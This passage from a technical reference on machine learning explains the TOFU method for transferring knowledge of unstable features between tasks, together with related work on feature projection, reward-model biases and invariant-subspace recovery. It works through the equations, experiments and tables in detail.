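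The loss increases with the distance between $A$ and $B$ and decreases with the distance between $A$ and $M$, so training pulls the two correct batches together and pushes the mistakes away. The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to the mistakes exceeds the squared distance between the correct batches by at least the margin $\delta$, which Bao and colleagues set to 0.3 in all experiments. Without the margin, a useless encoder that gave every input the same numbers would have a loss of zero instead of 0.3 (own calculation).

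The encoder minimizes the expected loss summed over all ordered pairs of environments and all labels:

$$\min_{f_Z}\;\sum_{i\neq j}\,\sum_{y}\;\mathbb E_{A,B,M}\big[\mathcal L(A,B,M)\big]$$

Summing the loss over labels matters when the unstable feature has many values. In the five-colour version of Colored MNIST, a classifier that predicts from colour gets images with a given label right only when they have that label's colour, so the images it gets wrong have the other four colours. The loss for that label separates one colour from a mixture of four, and the sum over all five labels can separate every colour from the rest.

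### Why the comparison stays within one label

Suppose the classifier relies on the ground. Its correct set contains cows on grass and camels on sand, and its mistake set contains cows on sand and camels on grass. Both sets contain grass and sand, but they differ in whether the ground matches the animal. An encoder trained to tell the sets apart would have to learn that match, which is of no use for sheep. Among cows alone, however, the correct set shows grass and the mistake set shows sand, so the ground itself differs.

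In the earlier worked example, the unstable feature always agrees with the label in the correct set and never does in the mistake set. If both labels are equally common, the feature averages 0.5 in each set, but among examples with label 1, it averages 1 in the correct set and 0 in the mistake set (own calculation).

Bao and colleagues tested this choice by also training an encoder on batches drawn without regard to the label. They then used each encoder to protect a classifier on a new task from spurious features, across eight pairs of tasks from Colored MNIST and Beer Review. Test accuracy averaged 74.7% with comparisons within a label and 52.7% without them (own averages). The gap was widest on the digits. From odd to even digits, accuracy was 69.1% with the restriction and 19.2% without it, which is close to the 20% or so expected from random guessing. In a two-dimensional plot of the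 representation, even digits were separated by colour only when the encoder had compared examples within a label.

### Why the loss compares averages

Single examples don't reliably show how the sets differ, because a classifier gets some cows right on sand and some wrong on grass. Suppose 90% of the correctly classified cows stand on grass, against 40% of the misclassified ones. In a triplet of single cows, two correctly classified and one misclassified, comparing the ground they stand on would give the intended ordering only 49% of the time. It would give the opposite ordering 9% of the time and a tie 42% of the time (own calculation).

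Batch averages vary much less than single examples. The experiments used batches of 50. At that size, the share of grass would typically fall within 0.04 of 0.90 in a correct batch and within 0.07 of 0.40 in a mistake batch (own calculation), so two correct batches would almost always be closer to each other than to a mistake batch.

The method needs enough mistakes with each label. The smaller Waterbirds task has environments of 298 and 250 images. If its labels are balanced, a classifier would have to misclassify 40% of the images in the smaller environment to make 50 different mistakes for each label (own calculation). A classifier that makes no mistakes in another environment, like $f_2$ in the earlier worked example, produces no triplets.

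### The theorem and its proof

The theoretical argument concerns the unstable feature itself, before any encoder enters. Let $Z$ be the unstable feature, $C$ the stable one and $Y$ a label that is 0 or 1. Theorem 1 in its full version assumes the following:

- $Z$ and $C$ are independent given $Y$.
- Within each correct set and each mistake set, both labels are equally common, and so are all values of $Z$.
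- The unstable correlation is positive in both environments and stronger in the one where the classifier was trained: $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_i)>\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_j)>0$.

The result also inherits the assumption that $f_i$ has learned the true probability of each label, so it applies to sets weighted by those probabilities. Take batches $A$ and $B$ from the correct set and $M$ from the mistake set, all from $E_j$ and all with the same label. With $\bar Z$ for a batch average, Bao and colleagues prove that

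$$\big\lVert \bar Z(A)-\bar Z(B)\big\rVert<\big\lVert \bar Z(A)-\bar Z(M)\big\rVert$$

with probability one once the batches are large enough. The loss asks the encoder to reproduce this ordering.

The proof is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no feature. $m_y$ is the share of a set's examples that have label $y$ and $Z=1$. A superscript $\checkmark$ marks the correct set, and $\times$ marks the mistake set.

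1. Because both labels are equally common, the covariance in any of the sets is $\tfrac12(m_1-m_0)$.
2. By the 2021 theorem on the flipped correlation, the covariance is negative in the mistake set, so $m_1^{\times}<m_0^{\times}$. The environment as a whole has a positive covariance and is a mixture of the two sets, so the covariance in the correct set must be positive, and $m_1^{\checkmark}>m_0^{\checkmark}$.
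3. Because $Z$ is 1 in half of each set, $m_0+m_1=\tfrac12$. Combined with the inequalities in step 2, this gives $m_1^{\times}<\tfrac14<m_1^{\checkmark}$ and $m_0^{\checkmark}<\tfrac14<m_0^{\times}$.
4. The average of $Z$ among examples with label $y$ is $2m_y$. For either label, this average therefore differs between the correct and the mistake set.
5. As the batches grow, the averages of $A$ and $B$ approach the same number, by the law of large numbers, and the average of $M$ approaches a different one. The distance between $A$ and $B$ shrinks to zero, while the distance between $A$ and $M$ does not.

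Corollary 1, which summarizes step 3, has its inequalities reversed. As printed, it amounts to $m_1^{\times}>m_1^{\checkmark}$ and $m_0^{\times}<m_0^{\checkmark}$, the opposite of what its own proof derives. The worked example confirms that the proof is right, since $m_1$ is 0 in the mistake set and ½ in the correct set. The error appears in both the preprint and the version that Bao and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where the proof of the theorem repeats it. The theorem still holds because step 5 needs only that the two averages differ, and the distance between them is the same whichever is larger. The loss is also unaffected because it uses only distances.

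The theorem does not cover the full training procedure. It assumes two labels, while the digit tasks have five. It also covers only classifiers trained in the environment with the stronger correlation and applied to the one with the weaker correlation, while the loss uses both directions. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the encoder finds the unstable feature in practice.

### How well the encoder recovers a planted feature

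To measure this, Bao and colleagues trained the encoder on a source task, applied it to a target task, and divided the target examples with each label into two clusters of nearby representations. They then compared the clusters with the true values of the spurious feature, using three measures. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains only one value of the feature. Completeness is high when all examples with the same value fall into the same cluster. V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. With $K$ for the cluster and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the usual formulas are

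$$h=1-\frac{H(Z\mid K)}{H(Z)},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(K\mid Z)}{H(K)},\qquad V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

All three range from 0 to 1. The comparison method was a plain triplet encoder, which pulls together source examples with the same label and does not use the environments.

| Source task → target task | Homogeneity, TOFU | Completeness, TOFU | V-measure, TOFU | V-measure, plain triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
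| Odd digits → even digits | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Even digits → odd digits | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Look → aroma | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Look → palate | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Aroma → look | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Aroma → palate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Palate → look | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Palate → aroma | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

On the beer reviews, the clusters nearly match the split by artificial word. The digits score lower on homogeneity because two clusters cannot separate five colours. If colour agrees with the label in 90% of the target images, as the reported correlation of 0.87 implies, the highest possible homogeneity with two clusters is about 0.70 (own calculation). The scores of 0.68 and 0.67 are close to that maximum.

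The plain triplet encoder does surprisingly well in half the cases. It groups examples by label, and since the spurious feature predicts the label, it often encodes that feature too. From even to odd digits it is almost as good as TOFU. On the beer reviews its V-measure is either 0.30 or about 0.80, which looks more like two outcomes of training than a gradual effect of the task. Bao and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores over repeated runs, so the gap for any single pair of tasks is uncertain. The more reliable difference is that TOFU never scored below 0.79.

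### Faces and an attribute nobody labelled

CelebA is a harder test because it has many spurious features, none of them added deliberately. Bao and colleagues trained the encoder on the eyeglasses task, then used it to cluster the faces of the hair-colour task. They compared the clusters on the attribute Male, which the method was not given. Among the target faces without blond hair, the more common gender made up 76% overall. It made up 71% of one TOFU cluster and 85% of the other, a gap of 14 points. EIIL, which infers environments from the target data alone, produced groups with 75% and 77%, a gap of 2 points. A random split would give about zero.

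The encoder transferred some information about gender between tasks, more than EIIL found without a source task. But a clean separation of men and women would give a gap of 100 points. On the scale used for the beer reviews, these clusters have a homogeneity of only about 0.02 with respect to gender (own calculation from the rounded percentages). The clusters differ mostly in something other than gender, which may be another unstable attribute or something the encoder should not have learned.

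### What else the encoder may absorb

According to the theorem, the true unstable feature has the ordering that lowers the loss, but an encoder with this ordering may not have learned the unstable feature. Within a label, any property of the input whose average differs between the correct and mistake sets can lower the loss. A small difference may be enough, since an encoder can enlarge it until it exceeds the margin.

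The stable feature itself can be such a property, even when all the theorem's assumptions hold. The calculation below, made for this reference, uses Case A again, where the features are as reliable as in the two-label Colored MNIST. Each entry is the share of examples in which a feature agrees with the label.

| | Environment 1: correct set | Environment 1: mistake set | Environment 2: correct set | Environment 2: mistake set |
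|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, sets weighted by probabilities | 96% | 69% | 95% | 31% |
| Shape, sets weighted by probabilities | 83% | 44% | 80% | 58% |
| Colour, sets split by best guesses | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shape, sets split by best guesses | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Shape differs between the theorem's weighted correct and mistake sets in both environments. In environment 1 the difference is 39 points, compared with 26 for colour. An encoder trained on these sets could lower its loss by encoding shape. The algorithm instead splits examples by best guesses, which gives shape the same average in both sets, so TOFU can isolate colour here for a reason its theorem doesn't cover.

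When the best guesses follow the stable feature instead, as in Case B, the encoder learns that feature, and the method protects the target classifier against it rather than against the unstable feature. Real networks often use a mixture of features, so the representation may also contain a mixture.

Label noise also causes mistakes. Some photographs in the "cow" mistake set may be there because an annotator mislabelled a camel. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover label noise or shifts between environments, but they point out that the method still worked on Colored MNIST, which includes deliberately wrong labels.

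That experiment covers only one kind of noise. Bao and colleagues changed the labels first and then chose each image's colour to match the changed label. Among images with the same recorded label, colour is therefore unrelated to whether the label is wrong, and mislabelled digits are as common in the correct set as in the mistake set. The noise also helps because it makes shape a weaker predictor than colour, which leads the first classifiers to rely on colour.

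Annotation errors usually happen after the photograph is taken, so a mislabelled camel still tends to stand on sand. A classifier that follows the ground will call it a camel, which puts the photograph in the mistake set for "cow". Suppose that the ground matches the true animal in 80% of photographs, that annotators mislabel 10% at random, and that the classifier follows the ground alone. The animal then matches its recorded label in 97% of the correct set but only 69% of the mistake set (own calculation), so learning the animal's shape as well as the ground would help the encoder tell the sets apart. If the classifier followed the animal instead, every mistake would be a mislabelled photograph, and nothing in the sets would identify the ground as the unstable feature. The experiment with noisy digits tests neither situation.

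For shifts between environments, Bao and colleagues point to CelebA, where classifiers trained on younger faces were applied to older ones and vice versa. A classifier trained on young faces may misclassify an older face because its training data included few like it. If such mistakes are more common among, for example, blurred or badly lit photographs, the encoder can reduce its loss by encoding blur or lighting, although neither predicts the label. The damage may be small if the representation has room for both lighting and gender, but with only two clusters per label, a split by lighting leaves less room for a split by gender. TOFU performed well on the target task despite the change in age, so the method can tolerate some shift, but this result does not show how much of the representation reflects that shift.

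## Protecting a new task that has only one environment

Suppose the target task is to tell sheep from antelopes, and all the labelled photographs come from one country, where most sheep stand on grass and most antelopes on sand. TOFU's target stage uses the encoder from the cow and camel task to sort the new photographs by ground, then trains a classifier that has to do well on each kind of ground.

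### From photographs to clusters to a loss

After encoding the target examples, Bao and colleagues take two steps:

1. For each label $y$, divide the examples with that label into $n_c$ clusters by K-means. This procedure places $n_c$ centres among the encoded examples, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
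2. Train a new classifier $f$ with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

With $C_i^y$ for the $i$-th cluster of label $y$, and $\mathcal L$ for the average loss of $f$ on a cluster, the second step solves

$$\min_f\;\max_{i,\,y}\;\mathcal L(C_i^y)$$

The encoder only sorts the examples. The classifier works from the original photographs and learns its own features.

Suppose there are 100 photographs of sheep, 80 on grass and 20 on sand, and 100 of antelopes, 80 on sand and 20 on grass. For simplicity, the encoder outputs a single number, close to 0 for grass and close to 1 for sand. With two clusters per label, K-means puts one centre near 0 and one near 1, which splits each kind of animal into a cluster of 80 and a cluster of 20. We can then compare a classifier that predicts the label from the ground with one that predicts it from the animal but misclassifies a quarter of the photographs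 on either ground. The loss is 1 for each error (own calculation).

| | Loss when following the ground | Loss when following the animal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sheep on grass | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 sheep on sand | 1 | 0.25 |
| 80 antelopes on sand | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 antelopes on grass | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average over all 200 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Worst cluster | 1 | 0.25 |

ERM prefers the classifier that follows the ground, and group DRO over the clusters prefers the one that follows the animal.

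This result depends on clustering each label separately. If K-means ran on all 200 photographs at once, one cluster would contain every photograph on grass and the other every photograph on sand. The classifier that follows the ground would make 20 errors in each cluster of 100, a loss of 0.20, while the other classifier would have a loss of 0.25. Group DRO would then choose the classifier that follows the ground, just as ERM does. Using a single cluster per label gives the same losses and the same wrong choice.

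Two clusters can also be too few. Suppose that 70 of the sheep stand on grass, 20 on snow and 10 on sand, and that the encoder places sand much closer to grass than to snow. K-means then puts grass and sand in one cluster and snow in the other. A classifier that gets every sheep on sand wrong has a loss of 0.125 on the mixed cluster (10 errors in 80), below the 0.25 of the classifier that follows the animal. With a third cluster, the sheep on sand would form their own group, where the first classifier would have a loss of 1.

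Bao and colleagues used two clusters per label in all their main experiments, even for digits with five colours. This can work because one colour dominates each label. If K-means separates that colour from the four rare ones, a classifier that follows colour misclassifies the whole cluster of rare colours. On the ASK2ME abstracts, using more clusters made the results vary less between runs but hardly improved accuracy. Bao and colleagues attribute this to those data having a single dominant spurious attribute, and expect more clusters to help where the biases are more complicated.

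No number of clusters helps if the target data contain no counterexamples. If every sheep stood on grass, K-means would still divide the sheep into two clusters, but by some other property, and a classifier that relied on the ground would make no errors in either cluster.

### Why a stable source classifier is not enough

A simpler plan would be to train a stable classifier on the source task, which has several environments, and reuse its feature extractor in the target classifier. The feature extractor is the part of a neural network that turns the input into a list of numbers. A final layer, or head, combines those numbers into a prediction, and the target classifier would get a new head trained for the new labels.

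This fails because training for stability constrains only the predictions, so the extractor can still encode the unstable feature. Suppose an extractor outputs one number for shape, $s$, and one for colour, $z$. A source head that computes $1\cdot s+0\cdot z$ ignores colour, so its predictions are stable even though the extractor still outputs $z$. The new head learns its weights from target data in which colour predicts the label, so ordinary training will give $z$ a large weight. Features that describe the shapes of odd digits may describe even digits poorly, which would make colour even more useful to the new head.

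Bao and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, with a source classifier trained by the 2021 method on the correct and mistake sets. Its accuracy on odd digits was 70.9% in a test environment where colour was misleading, so its predictions were largely stable. With the same extractor and a new head for even digits, accuracy was 14.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 11.2% when the extractor could change during target training, and 11.6% when both tasks were trained together on a shared extractor.

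More recently, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. They then froze the extractor and trained a new head for the same task on the ordinary, biased training data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% with an extractor trained by ERM. The task had not changed, so unfamiliar labels cannot explain the drop. A separate linear classifier predicted gender from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. They caution that this does not show that the original head used gender, and that differences in how the two heads were trained may explain part of the drop.

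Some methods do constrain the extractor, by matching the distribution of its features across the source environments. But a feature can be equally common in two environments and still relate differently to the label. Bao and colleagues give the example of younger and older faces. If both groups have the same share of men, matching the distributions removes information about age but can leave gender in place. The link between gender and blond hair may still differ between the groups, for instance because more of the older people have white hair, and a classifier's mistakes can reveal that difference.

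### The 2022 transfer experiments

Bao and colleagues ran twelve transfers between pairs of tasks from four datasets, always with a single training environment for the target task. The oracle was again group DRO with the true groups. In the table, "reused" means a frozen source extractor, "fine-tuned" means one that could change during training on the target task, and "joint" means training both tasks together. The averages in rows that cover several transfers were calculated for this report, except in the last row.

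| Target accuracy (%) | ERM | Reused | Fine-tuned | Joint | TOFU | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd → even digits | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| Even → odd digits | 9.7 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| Beer Review (6 transfers) | 55.4 | 28.7 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| ASK2ME (2 transfers) | 75.5 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Waterbirds (2 transfers) | 78.5 | 91.2 | 80.1 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
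| All 12 transfers | 55.2 | 43.7 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 79.3 | 79.6 |

TOFU was the best non-oracle method in all twelve transfers, and its average was within 0.3 points of the oracle's. Its lead over the oracle on even digits was well within the variation between runs.

TOFU beat ERM by an average of 30 points across the eight transfers with an artificial colour or word, and by 11 points across the four with abstracts or birds (own calculation). The abstract and bird tests were also easier for a classifier that relied on the spurious feature, because the mention of breast cancer and the bird's background were only uninformative in the test environment, whereas the artificial features were misleading.

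Reusing the source extractor worked fairly well on the birds and very badly on the beer reviews. Bao and colleagues explain that low-level image patterns, such as edges, are useful for many tasks, while the words that praise a beer's look differ from those that praise its palate. TOFU is less affected because it transfers only the unstable feature. They suggest that all the standard methods did poorly on digits because the digit network started from random weights, while the other networks started from pretrained representations.

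### Choosing settings from biased validation data

The target task has no unbiased data for choosing a method's settings, because its validation examples follow the same distribution as its training examples. Bao and colleagues therefore used the encoder to cluster the validation examples, as they had the training examples, and chose the settings that performed best on the worst cluster. On CelebA, they found that this criterion agreed well with robustness on the test data.

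Bao and colleagues chose settings for ERM and the standard transfer methods by average validation accuracy, because those methods have no groups to check. TOFU therefore differs from them in how its settings were chosen as well as in how it was trained. With one environment of aroma reviews and an encoder from the look task, TOFU reached about 75% on aroma. The 2021 method reached only about 68% with two environments of aroma reviews, which Bao and colleagues attribute to choosing its settings by average accuracy. Some of TOFU's 23-point average lead over the best standard method probably has the same cause.

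Checking performance on clusters also can't detect when the encoder has learned the wrong feature, because the training and validation clusters are then wrong in the same way.

### Faces and 38 other attributes

In the CelebA experiment, the encoder came from the eyeglasses task and the target task was to recognize blond hair. Only the older of the two age groups was available for training and validation. For each of 38 other attributes, such as gender or heavy makeup, Bao and colleagues divided the test faces into four groups by that attribute and hair colour, and recorded the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

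| Method | Worst-group accuracy, averaged over 38 attributes | Worst-group accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.01% | 22.86% |
| Best other method on average: fine-tuning a source model with matched features | 66.80% | 34.48% |
| TOFU | 84.86% | 66.67% |

Five of the other methods were designed to remove spurious features using only the target data, and four of them did worse than ERM. This fits the argument that one dataset is not enough to identify which features are spurious.

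A few attributes have a large effect on the averages. ERM scored exactly 0% on five of them: goatee, no beard, sideburns, necktie and five o'clock shadow. Such scores can come from groups with very few faces. Without those five, TOFU's lead over ERM falls from 24 points to 15, but TOFU still leads every other method by at least 14 (own calculation).

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the unstable features. Blond hair is the rarer label in CelebA, and each cluster contains only one label, so group DRO can give more weight to blond faces regardless of what distinguishes the clusters. That alone might help with groups such as blond men. It might also explain why worst-group accuracy for gender nearly tripled even though the clusters only weakly separated men from women. The comparison does not include group DRO over the two hair colours alone, or over random clusters within each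 colour, which would show how much the encoder contributed.

### When tasks share spurious features

TOFU relies on the source and target tasks sharing spurious features. Bao and colleagues cite further evidence that such overlap is common, including studies that found gender bias both in systems that extract relations between people and things and in systems that identify who did what to whom. In computer vision, researchers found the same geographical bias in ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, three large image collections used for object recognition. These examples show that related tasks can share a bias, but not how a researcher could confirm this for a new task with only one environment.

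The twelve transfers do not test the assumption, because the researchers made sure that both tasks in each pair had the same spurious feature. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU does not apply when the two tasks have no biases in common.

A further experiment with coloured digits showed that partial overlap gives partial protection. The target task was to distinguish 6, 7 and 8, with red, blue and green as the spurious colours. Each of three source tasks involved only two of those colours.

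| Source tasks used to train the encoder | TOFU's target accuracy |
|---|---|
| One pair of colours | 50% to 58% |
| Two pairs of colours | About 53% |
| All three pairs of colours | 72.3% |
| For comparison: ERM, without a source task | 26.8% |
| For comparison: oracle | 72.7% |

A second source task did not help. An encoder that has learned to separate red from blue and red from green may still place blue and green together. It learned to separate those two only from the third source task. Several source tasks can therefore cover what one leaves out, provided that together they include all the relevant differences.

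The target label must also not depend on the transferred feature. For example, if the new task were to name colours, an encoder trained to find colour would do harm.

If the two tasks come from different domains, such as photographs and drawings, the encoder may not detect the unstable feature in the new data. Bao and colleagues propose training a second network, an adversary, to predict the domain from the encoder's output, and training the encoder to make those predictions fail. They did not test this. It could weaken the encoder if the unstable feature is more common in one domain. If most of the photographs show grass and most of the drawings show sand, the encoder can remove information about the domain only by blurring the distinction between grass and sand, which it is supposed to make.

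*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested a related idea on reward models, which score a language model's answers and serve as a training signal. In an artificial task, the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the source data, four foods always came from one category, such as fruit, so "not a fruit" was a perfect but spurious rule. A reward model trained only on the source data often did no better than guessing on other categories, while a reward model also trained on unlabelled target data learned the right rule. This suggests that unlabelled target data can help across domains, but the method adapts the reward model itself rather than transferring knowledge of which features are unstable.

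### Suppressing gender for one task and testing on another

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues carried out a cross-task test with a different method. While training a network to recognize blond hair, they added a penalty on the distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. With $\mu(c,1)$ and $\mu(c,0)$ for the average features of men and women in class $c$, $C$ for the number of classes and $d$ for the number of features, the penalty is

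$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert \mu(c,1)-\mu(c,0)\rVert^2}{d}$$

The averages came from CelebA's gender labels, not from comparing environments. The experiment therefore tests whether suppressing a known feature for one task helps with another, but not whether instability can identify the right feature.

Deng and colleagues then froze the extractor and trained a new head on the standard biased data to recognize smiling. They did this for extractors from six training methods: ERM, group DRO, three methods that reweight examples (LfF, JTT and DebiAN), and DFR, which retrains only the head on balanced groups. They also measured how well a linear classifier could predict from the hair-colour features whether a person's mouth was open.

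| Method that trained the extractor | Worst-group accuracy on smiling, without → with the penalty | Change in overall accuracy on smiling | Change in accuracy on open mouths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 74.0% → 79.6% | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| ERM | 74.2% → 76.9% | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| DFR | 72.7% → 73.5% | −1.5 | −7.4 |
| LfF | 71.0% → 70.2% | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| JTT | 71.3% → 68.0% | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| DebiAN | 72.9% → 69.5% | −4.5 | −13.2 |

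Worst-group accuracy rose for three methods and fell for three. With only three runs each, some of the changes are uncertain, especially for DebiAN, whose results with the penalty varied by almost 10 points. Deng and colleagues note that visual information related to gender may be partly useful for recognizing smiles, but do not claim to have found the cause of the mixed results.

The last two columns suggest one explanation. An open mouth is a clue to a smile, and overall accuracy fell only for the four methods whose features lost much of their information about open mouths. Across the dataset, whether the mouth is open is only weakly correlated with gender (0.10), so a penalty aimed at gender can damage features that seem mostly unrelated to it. Six cases are too few to establish the pattern, but they are a reason to check what other information such an extractor has lost before reusing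 it.

### Projecting the feature out

Clustering changes the training objective and leaves the classifier free to learn any features. Another option is to delete the unstable feature from an existing representation. If a single direction $w$ of length 1 captures it, each example's representation $h$ becomes

$$\tilde h = h-\langle h,w\rangle\,w$$

where $\langle h,w\rangle$ is the amount of $h$ that lies along $w$. Projection works even when the target data contain no sheep on sand, whereas clustering needs such counterexamples to form a group. It is also cheap, since the extractor needs no further training.

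The direction $w$ may also carry information the task needs. Deng and colleagues point out that a direction drawn between the averages of two attribute groups partly reflects which classes the groups contain. In the example with 200 photographs, sheep make up 80% of the animals on grass and 20% of those on sand. If a network encodes the animal and ignores the ground, the average representations of the two grounds still differ by 0.6 times the difference between the average sheep and the average antelope (own calculation). Projecting out that direction would remove all of the difference between the two animals' averages, although the network never encoded the ground.

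According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier work suggests that methods of this kind remove task-relevant information along with the intended concept. Some variants keep more of that information but lose the guarantee that a linear classifier cannot recover the concept. The 2025 paper studies how to keep both the task-relevant information and the guarantee.

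In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (June 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues tried to limit the damage by learning two representations, one for the task and one for the spurious attribute. They remove from each representation the directions that the other's classifier uses, so that the spurious representation contains less information about the task. They get the spurious labels by automatically searching for concepts that strongly influence a biased classifier. They train both branches with group DRO, so one can see what projection adds to a group-based method.

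| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with inferred spurious labels | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 87.2% |
| The same, with two branches and projection | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| Group DRO with additional inferred groups | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| The same, with two branches and projection | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 92.0% |

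Projection helped on all four datasets when combined with the additional groups, which come from the method of Pezeshki and colleagues. Without those groups, it helped on two datasets and hurt on two, though most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, replacing the inferred spurious labels with the true ones raised the two-branch method's score without additional groups from 83.3% to 90.4%. Each test used a single task, so the results do not show whether a direction learned on one task is safe to remove on another.

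### Language models and reward models

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) examined that question in Gemma, a Google language model. The paper used university admissions decisions to find a set of directions that represents race in the model. Intervening on the same directions in a different kind of decision reduced a measure of racial bias from 7.28 to 2.67, with little change in the outcomes. But the directions did not carry over to differently worded prompts, or between prompts that state race and prompts that only imply it. The paper concludes that future work will probably need to tailor its methods to each setting.

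Removing shortcuts for one task can also reduce accuracy on another. *UNMASK* (2026) took classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied them, without further training, to sentiment and topic classification. Most methods for removing shortcuts slightly reduced accuracy on the new tasks. The paper suggests that the shortcuts included surface patterns that are useful elsewhere. On RoBERTa, one of the two language models tested, only JTT consistently improved transfer. In one RoBERTa comparison, JTT raised accuracy by 3.0 points, while LEACE, which erases a concept from the representation, lowered it by 3.6. These tests measured ordinary accuracy, so they do not show whether the classifiers became more robust on the new tasks.

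Transfer between datasets has produced a small gain in medicine. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) corrects a language model's classifications of clinical notes. Settings chosen on one collection of notes also worked on a second without retuning. When the patient's gender was swapped in the second collection, they reduced inconsistency from 37.2% to 33.9%.

A common concern about reward models is that they favour attractive formatting over good content. *SteerRM* (2026) found internal features related to formatting in one reward model and suppressed the same features in five others built on the same base model. All five improved on the hard part of the test, one of them by 28.4%. But some lost accuracy on the easy part, possibly because they had used formatting to judge whether an answer was clear and well structured. This is transfer between models rather than tasks, but the lost accuracy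 resembles the lost information about open mouths in the CelebA experiment.

Some biases of reward models do not lie along one direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that simple linear classifiers detected biases related to an answer's length, expressed uncertainty and position very well. But no single direction captured a preference for a particular style, and linear classifiers could not cleanly separate two kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Projecting out one direction is therefore unlikely to remove the style and sycophancy biases.

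Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated spurious features, correcting for one can shift training pressure onto the others. Correcting for length, for example, may lead to more sycophancy or more confident wording. The paper cites two earlier length corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

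## Finding the spurious subspace from class means and covariances

Projecting a spurious feature out of a representation requires knowing which directions it occupies. The projection methods described so far found those directions by looking for a particular attribute, such as gender or race. With several environments, comparing each class's mean and covariance across them can reveal the directions instead. If the average representation of a cow photograph differs between two countries along some direction, or if the representations vary more along it in one country than in the other, that direction is a candidate for removal.

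*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduces two algorithms based on this idea. ISR-Mean compares class means, and ISR-Cov compares class covariances. Neither uses a classifier's mistakes, so the results don't depend on which feature a first classifier relies on, but both algorithms assume a model of how the data are generated.

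### The linear Gaussian model

The model comes from earlier work by Rosenfeld and colleagues on the limits of IRM. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. It also has $d_c$ stable features, $z_c$, and $d_s$ spurious features, $z_e$, which follow normal distributions:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\;\sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\;\sigma_e^2 I)$$

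The mean $\mu_c$ and the variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. For example, the shape of cows has the same distribution in every country, but the ground they stand on does not. The identity matrix $I$ means that within a class, the features vary independently and all the spurious features have the same variance.

The learning algorithm does not receive these features separately. It receives an input $x$ that mixes them,

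$$x = Az_c + Bz_e$$

together with the label and the environment. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are fixed and unknown, and the combined matrix $[A,B]$ is invertible, so the mixing loses no information. The columns of $B$ span the spurious subspace, which contains every direction in which $x$ can move when the spurious features change.

The goal is the best classifier that uses only the stable features. In this model, it computes the log-odds of the label $+1$ as

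$$h^*(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma_c^2}\,\mu_c^\top z_c+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Under the model, a stable feature must have both a constant relation to the label and the same distribution within each class across environments. If one hospital's pneumonia cases are more severe than another's, its pneumonia patients may have larger shadows on their X-rays. A shadow of a given size may be equally strong evidence of pneumonia in both hospitals, but ISR-Mean would still treat shadow size as spurious because its average among pneumonia patients differs between them.

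### ISR-Mean

In environment $e$, the average input with label $+1$ is

$$\bar x_e=A\mu_c+B\mu_e$$

The first term is the same everywhere, so the averages of two environments differ by $B(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})$, which lies entirely in the spurious subspace. The algorithm collects these differences in four steps:

1. Compute the average input with label $+1$ in each of the $E$ environments.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the $E$ averages. PCA finds perpendicular directions and gives each one an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the averages along that direction.
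3. Keep the $d_c$ directions with the smallest eigenvalues and stack them as the rows of a matrix $P'$.
4. Train a linear classifier on $P'x$ by ERM, using the examples from all environments.

Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data in each environment and at least $d_s+1$ environments whose spurious means differ in enough directions. Under these assumptions, exactly $d_c$ eigenvalues are zero, the other $d_s$ are positive, and the classifier from step 4 is $h^*$.

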